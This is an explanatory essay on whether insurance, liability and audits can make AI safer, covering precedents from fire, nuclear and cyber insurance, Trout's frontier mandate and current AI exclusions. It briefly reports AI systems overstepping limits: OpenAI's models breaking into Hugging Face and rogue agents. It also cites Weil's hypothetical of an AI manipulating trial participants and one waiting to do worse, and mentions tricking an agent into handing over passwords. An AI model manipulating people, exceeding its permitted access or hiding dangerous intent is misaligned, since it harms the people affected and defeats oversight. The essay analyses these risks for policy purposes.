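Some precautions help people who don't pay for them. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing cars without it, because they can't tell which cars have it. Individual owners have no reason to count that benefit to others, but an insurer that covers many of those other cars does. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurance discounts for Lojack are often 20%.

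Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, reply that insurers mostly limit the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose insurance makes drivers cause 10% more accidents, and insurers' monitoring then prevents half of the increase. The roads are still more dangerous than they would be without insurance, so it would be odd to credit insurers with making them safer.

Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition rewards prevention. An insurer may spend money teaching a client to avoid accidents, then lose the client to a rival that spent nothing and can charge less. Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, not a form of regulation. Trout thinks this is misleading because even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour.

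The worked example suggests when each side is right. The firm with $20 billion in assets would take the precautions even without insurance, so insurance could only make it less careful or change nothing. The firm with $1 billion would take no precautions without insurance, so an insurer could make it much more careful. Whether insurance would make AI safer therefore depends on how careful developers are without it and how much an insurer can see.

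### Fire, cars and company directors

Supporters of using insurance to make AI safer often start with the example of fire insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's crowded wooden houses often burned down. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread knowledge about preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. A brick house also protects neighbouring houses, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products and developed many of the fire standards in today's building codes.

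Car insurers set up a safety institute in 1959 that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout and colleagues say that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But roads, medical care and traffic laws also improved, so this figure doesn't show how much insurers achieved. US workplace injuries fell 50% between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers pay for injuries and insurers had begun to inspect factories, but that figure doesn't separate the insurers' effect from that of the laws either.

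A study of monitored drivers provides better evidence. Some US insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting the insurer record how they drive. According to Trout, the study found that safer drivers were more likely to accept, but also that those who accepted became 30% safer, so monitoring changed how people drove as well as identifying the good drivers. However, it compared only insured drivers, with and without monitoring, so it doesn't answer Abraham and Schwarcz. Another study found strong evidence that having car insurance makes people drive less carefully.

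The most relevant evidence on companies comes from pollution. Researchers have found that firms with too few assets to pay for environmental damage take less care, and a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling found that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. Insurance appears to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and storage tank leaks, but its effect on frequent, minor pollution was weak and sometimes harmful.

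Insurance for company directors has a poorer record. It covers claims such as shareholder lawsuits over misconduct. In a 2007 study that Trout cites, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate wrongdoing. Another study found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid lawsuits, and do less to help them create a fair workplace. A liability insurer loses money when its client has to pay, so it can gain as much from a good legal defence as from preventing the harm.

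### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Like frontier AI now, nuclear power in the 1950s carried a small chance of an enormous accident and had hardly any past losses for insurers to learn from. Insurers would not offer cover, and utilities largely refused to build plants without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plants to carry insurance, clarified who was liable, capped that liability and promised government money for losses above the insurance.

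Insurers then formed a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on what they find. Its ratings of the plants correlate with reports from the government regulator and with the confidential safety index of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspectorate. So the pool can apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, as the insurer must in the worked example.

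Nuclear insurers also estimated the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running one reactor. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer. They may have been cautious rather than well informed, since insurers usually charge extra for a risk they don't understand. Even so, plant owners could judge the risk more realistically from their premiums than from the government's figure.

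*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US plants, although the regulator and the industry's inspectors were also working on those plants.

The cap on liability is more controversial. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI, argues that it makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). As the worked example suggests, a rich firm whose liability was capped at $1 billion would have no more reason to be careful than one that owned only $1 billion. The United States combined the cap with strict safety rules for reactors, but Weil doubts that anyone yet knows how to write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

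### Four lessons from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market for cyber insurance grow. Officials hoped insurers would work out which security measures prevented attacks and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance did little to make computer systems more secure. Schwarcz is the law professor who disputed Ben-Shahar and Logue's view of insurance in general, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

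In a second article, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw four lessons for AI.

The first is about data. Companies didn't have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers didn't know how common they were. Attackers also kept changing their methods, which made old figures unreliable. When claims for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers were caught by surprise and doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Companies can often keep AI failures quiet too, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI system wrote the malicious code.

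The second lesson is that insurers found it hard to judge how secure a client was. They mostly relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Insurers could have inspected clients' systems, but they feared losing clients to less demanding rivals. Most therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. As in the second case of the worked example, the client then pays the same whether or not it takes precautions.

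Third, insurers had little evidence about which precautions worked, so they didn't know which ones to demand. There is even less agreement about how to make an AI system safe.

The last lesson is that a single failure could cause losses for many clients at once. Insurers normally spread their risks by covering clients who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. But thousands of companies use the same operating systems and cloud providers, so cyber insurers limited how much cover they sold. A fault in a popular AI model could likewise affect most of an insurer's clients in a single day.

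Schwarcz and Wolff's most serious charge is that insurers in this position reduce their clients' liability rather than the harm. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers may not want a written record of which safeguards failed, because the victims could use it in court. The lack of a record helps the client's defence but prevents the insurer from learning which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and perhaps to require symbolic safeguards that look good in a lawsuit.

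Trout admits that this sometimes happens, but thinks cyber insurers have begun to learn. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They also agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which Tech Policy Press says they helped make standard. Insurers may also find AI easier to test than nuclear power, because they can cheaply attack a working AI system to see whether it fails.

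Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, US cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums, even though the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. But this shows only that premiums were high enough in total, and an insurer can profit from careless clients if it charges them enough. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated, but Abraham can believe this and still doubt that insurance will make AI safer.

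The two sides agree that insurers need better information. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make AI companies report harmful incidents and to require audits and tests. Trout also supports transparency rules. Independent audits could help especially with the second lesson, because an insurer could base its discounts on an auditor's findings. Those discounts would reward real safety only if the auditor checked more than companies' answers to another questionnaire.

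### Trout's narrow mandate

Cristian Trout has made the most detailed case for compulsory AI insurance. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need. Trout did the research before joining AIUC and without its funding, but companies like AIUC would probably gain business if governments made the insurance compulsory.

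The first step in Trout's framework is to ask what already makes companies careless, because an insurer can improve on the uninsured outcome only if that outcome is flawed. The second is to ask whether insurers could correct the problem despite moral hazard.

Being judgment-proof is not the main problem for the largest AI companies. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at roughly $20 billion, and concludes that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay that much themselves. Smaller developers probably could not. In 2025, Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, and both have grown a great deal since.

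Other problems affect even rich developers. They are racing for a market that may have only a few winners. A developer pays for its own safety research, but rivals can copy the results. One company's disaster would also hurt the whole industry, which tempts each company to free-ride on the others' safety work. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

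Trout finds that insurers do most to prevent losses when they specialise in one industry, cover a few large clients and could lose a great deal from a single accident. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

A broad mandate would waste this potential. If thousands of AI companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for them, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims to show them what to charge. Trout instead proposes a mandate with these features:

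- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It would cover only named catastrophic risks, including those that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and biological or nuclear harm.
- Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more.
- The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.
- A developer could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

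The last rule matters because the largest technology companies already own captive insurers. A developer that insured itself through a captive would be paying premiums to its own subsidiary, which would be too dependent on it to act as a check.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this much cover for such an unfamiliar risk. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual and insure one another. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool, as they did for nuclear power, though premiums would be higher. The mutual or pool would probably have a monopoly, so it could pay for safety research without the risk of losing clients to a rival. Insurers are also exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, so a mutual might be able to set safety conditions that would be legally risky for developers to agree on among themselves.

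A mutual of AI developers would not be fully independent, because the companies it inspected would own it. But its members would have good reason to examine one another's safety work. If five developers shared the risk equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. Members of the chemical industry's scheme in the 1990s, by contrast, lost little directly when another member broke the rules. The AI developers could still agree on lax conditions if they all underestimated the risk or expected the government to pay for anything above the coverage limit.

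That limit may also be too low. With $2 billion of cover, an insurer in the worked example would bear only a fifth of the $10 billion in harm. The precautions would save the insurer $10 million. Even if it passed all of that on to the firm, the firm would save only $15 million in total, and the precautions cost $20 million. Cover would have to exceed $3 billion before the firm acted. An insurer with a monopoly could insist on the precautions, but the members of a mutual might not vote for a rule that cost them more than it saved.

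Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price the risk from a particular company's technology, but argues that crude premiums are still useful. A premium that rises with how widely a developer deploys its models discourages it from deploying them too fast, even if it does not reward careful engineering. A fixed premium in the worked example would have this effect too, because the firm might give up a project that wasn't worth $100 million a year to it. Trout also accepts that relying on insurers could slow governments in developing their own AI expertise.

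### Liability and risks too large to insure

Insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless they are legally liable for it, because a liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier AI, which had suggested that insurance alone could be enough.

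Liability for AI is limited at present. In the United States, an injured person usually has to prove that the developer neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a criminal still uses its model for a huge scam, the victims will probably lose if they sue the developer. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability.

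Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI. The law already applies it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who have to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Trout adds that insurers would gain less from skilled lawyers under strict liability. When liability depends on negligence, an insurer with a monopoly may even oppose better safety practices, because courts could then expect all its clients to follow them.

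Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual argument for strict liability ignores the effects of expanding liability. Expanding it could make cover harder to buy. The US market for liability insurance almost collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and one lesson was that insurers need the law to be fairly stable. A sudden change in liability that was meant to involve insurers could therefore drive them away.

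Even strict liability can't make AI developers pay in full for the worst disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any insurance policy, and if it killed everyone, no one could sue. Weil calls these risks uninsurable and proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

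In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for these injuries, and also for having taken the risk that a similar but more cunning system would wait for a chance to do something much worse.

Adding the risk of a catastrophe to the damages for near misses works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion for any one incident, and its models could cause a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, a court can add $2 billion to the damages each time, and the developer will have paid for the whole risk. If only ten happen, the court would have to add $200 billion each time, which the developer can't pay.

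Courts would also have to estimate how likely and how bad the larger catastrophe was, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. And a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might provide no near misses. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that developers would then have too little reason to reduce the risk. Weil suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve powerful models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs.

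## Who insures AI today, and on what terms?

Most insurance for AI today comes from ordinary business policies that do not mention it. A company buys general liability insurance in case it injures someone, professional liability insurance in case its advice is wrong, and cyber insurance in case its computer systems are breached. If an AI system causes the kind of loss that one of these policies covers, the insurer may have to pay, because the policy does not exclude AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and a few specialists sell separate cover for it.

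### Silent cover

Which policy applies can depend on how someone describes the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a fake video of an executive looks like crime. It may also be unclear whether AI caused a loss or was only in the background. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also raised the question of who counts as a "user" under a policy. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs told them to check how their policies define the term. If it means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

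Silent cover is useful to a client whose insurer pays, but it does nothing to make AI safer, because an insurer that doesn't know its client uses AI can't charge more for a dangerous system or ask for a test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, though this figure doesn't show how much insurers will lose. Cristian Trout and two of his co-authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO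 Says* (Saini, 2026).

Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks, which ordinary policies turned out to cover even though nobody had priced the risk. The NotPetya attack of 2017 made the problem hard to ignore. Starting in January 2020, Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, phased in a requirement that its members state whether each policy covered or excluded cyberattacks. Separate cyber policies had meanwhile grown into a large business, and many people in the industry expect AI insurance to follow the same path.

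### The new exclusions

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. (It shares its initials with the unrelated organisation behind ISO/IEC 42001.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

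- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, from general liability cover.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. A court may have to decide whether a hiring program that produces only a score is creating a "response".

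W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, proposed a much wider exclusion that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services "incorporating" it. If a customer fell off a faulty ladder and wrongly alleged that AI had designed it, the insurer could refuse to pay. CSIS calls this excessive. Such an exclusion also gives companies no reason to improve their systems, because a hospital that tests its sepsis program loses the same cover as one that doesn't.

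More than 60 US insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, another large insurer, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably go on to use the exclusions they had filed. Nobody seems to know how many businesses have lost cover so far, since each state's regulator sees only the filings made in that state.

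CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table that is weak evidence for it. The table comes from *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report by the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. It sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. However, the Geneva Association adapted the table from an analysis that the broker Aon published in 2023, long before the new forms existed. Many of the combinations, such as a patent dispute under employment insurance, were also never likely to be covered.

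### Nine tests of insurability

Baruch Berliner, who worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
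| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | Faulty code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Moderate losses | Fines and damage to reputation can be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | There is little data yet, though there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Clients who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check clients' systems and safeguards |
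| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that clients can pay | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy clients | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that fits the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

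In its summary, the Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as criteria that AI fails to meet. CSIS rates five of the other criteria as causing some difficulty and one as causing very little. Jia and colleagues accept that these ratings are subjective. They also think older kinds of AI with one narrow task meet the criteria fairly well, so a sepsis program should be easier to insure than a chatbot.

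CSIS lists three losses to show why the average loss is so hard to estimate: 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a fraud that used fake videos of executives, and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But CSIS wrongly treats these different kinds of event as one kind of failure. Averaging them is like averaging car accidents with lawsuits against carmakers. Insurers could make some progress by estimating each kind separately, once they have enough cases.

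Information asymmetry is the failure that outside checks could do most to repair. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but Trout and colleagues reasonably take the gap as a warning. There are also signs of adverse selection. When Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and demand was higher among companies that had already had a severe failure.

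### How one faulty model defeats pooling

Pooling risks works only if losses rarely happen together, as cyber insurers found. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year, can expect about ten losses. If the clients' losses are unrelated, the chance of more than 20 losses is below 0.2%, so $20 million will almost always cover every claim.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. Each client's risk is the same as before, and the insurer's average yearly loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. If it collects $10 million a year in premiums, it would need a century to collect that much. Adding clients normally makes an insurer's losses more predictable, but it doesn't help when they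 all use the same model, because each new client adds to the loss in the worst year.

A real fault would not hurt every client, because a bank and a law firm use a model differently. But one that affected only 5% of them would cost $50 million, well above the $20 million that was enough when losses were unrelated. Using several models gives limited protection because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only clearly new problem that AI poses for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

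Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This protects the insurer but leaves a business without cover for a fault it can neither see nor fix. The business may not recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers have similar terms.

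### What the specialists cover and inspect

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees a target with the client, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Its experts examine the system first, and the price depends on the error rate, according to the Geneva Association. This comes close to insuring trustworthiness as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because the policy specifies something the system should do and pays out if the system doesn't. Where the policy covers the client's own losses, nobody has to prove in court who was to blame.

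Armilla sells cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, of up to $25 million per client for errors, false outputs and some breaches of regulations. It also assesses the quality of clients' models (Carrier Management, 2025). In January 2026, Testudo began insuring medium-sized and large companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. In June, CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven of its existing types of policy. CSIS mentions Testudo's data on lawsuits but does not describe Testudo or CFC testing clients' systems, so both may check clients much less than Munich Re does. Beazley, another insurer, asks clients set questions about how they govern AI, an approach that cyber insurers first used with poor results.

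The highest coverage limits are between $25 million and $50 million per client. That might be enough for a company that sells one hiring program, but not for a disaster caused by a widely used model. Some products also exclude the businesses that understand their AI least. For example, an addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service like ChatGPT.

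Buyers also can't rely on insurers' advertising. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public descriptions. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, and they warn that the contracts would probably cover far fewer.

### A standard, an audit and a policy from one company

AIUC, which Goldman (2025) introduced in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, links its insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. A company that wants cover goes through these steps:

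1. It installs the safeguards that the standard requires. Against false answers, for example, it adds a filter that checks whether the agent's sources support what it says.
2. Third-party evaluators test the agent, which must reach set scores.
3. AIUC certifies the agent and offers up to $50 million of cover.
4. The evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so the requirements can change too.

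AIUC-1 is a more demanding check of the product than ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't mention false answers. But AIUC-1 has no requirements for the company that supplies the underlying model, so it can do little about a fault in that model that would affect thousands of clients at once.

Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes AIUC as a firm that both certifies and insures AI agents, which gives it conflicting incentives. It gains customers if more agents pass, as TRUSTe did with websites, and it gains from any warning that makes businesses want AI insurance. But an insurer loses money when it certifies a dangerous agent, whereas TRUSTe had no such losses from the websites it certified. How much this restrains AIUC depends on how much of each claim it would pay itself. If other insurers paid most of it, AIUC's incentives would be closer to those of a verifier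 that earns its income from fees.

Trout and colleagues disclose the conflict in their comparison of AIUC-1 with rival standards, and state that their other co-authors take no position on AIUC-1's relative merits. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't show whether the certificates are reliable. To help establish that, AIUC could publish how many agents fail and how often certified clients make claims, and let someone it doesn't pay retest a random sample. Standards bodies can become financially independent of their sponsors, as Underwriters Laboratories did when it stopped depending on insurers' money.

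### Has the cover reduced losses?

There seems to be no good evidence yet that specialist cover has made AI safer. None of these insurers appears to have published claims data that would show it, and with so few claims there would be little to compare. Even if certified agents caused fewer losses, the reason might be that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. A better test would follow companies before and after they bought cover, and compare them with similar companies that applied at the same time but had to wait.

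Medicine has a more encouraging precedent. The Closed Claims Project collected insurers' records of malpractice claims against US anaesthetists and used them to develop safety measures. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply. However, the project could study many claims about fairly similar procedures, while AI insurers have few claims, and those are less alike. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone has also been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may involve systems that nobody uses any more.

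### The cover that frontier developers have

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, citing people familiar with the policy, which Aon arranged. That sum is a fifth of the copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds, and less than a sixth of the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposed for each frontier developer. Kalinich has said that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capital for companies like these.

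Both developers have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside for bad years and may save tax, but any claim it pays comes out of the group's own money. If OpenAI's captive charged a higher premium for a risky model, OpenAI would be moving money between its own accounts, and it could replace the captive's managers if they refused to cover the model. There would be an outside check only if the captive passed part of the risk to an independent reinsurer, which would have a reason to inspect the model and could refuse to cover it.

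### CSIS's four recommendations

In a paper funded by Fathom, CSIS makes four recommendations for how the US government could make AI easier to insure. One is to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which Fathom promotes.

CSIS recommends starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, with some protection from penalties, as pilots do with near misses. The law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Even Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting, and the database would cost little. But it would not produce failure rates by itself, though CSIS seems to expect it to. It would also need figures on use, because fifty reports of faulty sepsis alerts imply a much higher failure rate if hospitals received a thousand alerts than if they received a million. Voluntary reports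 may also come mostly from careful companies. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than security flaws, which is true when a system invents a medical code but not when someone finds a trick that makes an agent hand over passwords.

CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to meet with federal officials, recommend how broad exclusions should be, and identify what businesses can still insure. Insurers would have to declare by a deadline whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it, or covers it silently, by neither mentioning nor excluding it. This would at least tell buyers how their policies treat AI, although CSIS admits that it would prompt some new exclusions. Lloyd's required policies to either cover or exclude cyberattacks explicitly, and the regulators should do the same for AI, because silent policies can leave courts to decide what is covered.

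The most ambitious recommendation is a government backstop for catastrophes, modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act. Under figures CSIS takes from Trout and colleagues, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by the industry would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. If the pool held $30 billion, a $100 billion disaster would still cost taxpayers about $70 billion. The pool has the same advantage as Trout's mutual, because developers would share the cost of one another's disasters.

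CSIS proposes that Congress prepare the backstop but delay it until there is better data. A promise of government money can make developers and insurers less careful long before anyone claims it, and CSIS itself cites evidence that the US terrorism backstop had this effect. Its argument that the backstop would cost nothing if nobody needed it doesn't account for this moral hazard. The law would also have to define which losses count, which is harder for AI than for a nuclear accident at a known plant, because a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of companies. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed for years whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under an exclusion for acts of war.

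Finally, CSIS proposes licensing IVOs and speeding up the standards they need, so that insurers could see how clients really use AI. It reports Gabriel Weil's concern that developers will shop around for a lenient verifier, as sellers of risky investments did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that IVOs would need a public licence, but the threat of being struck off did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. CSIS argues more convincingly that insurers who rely on IVOs have their own money at stake. This would help if insurers retested some of the systems that IVOs had passed, instead of accepting the certificates as cyber insurers accepted their clients' questionnaires.
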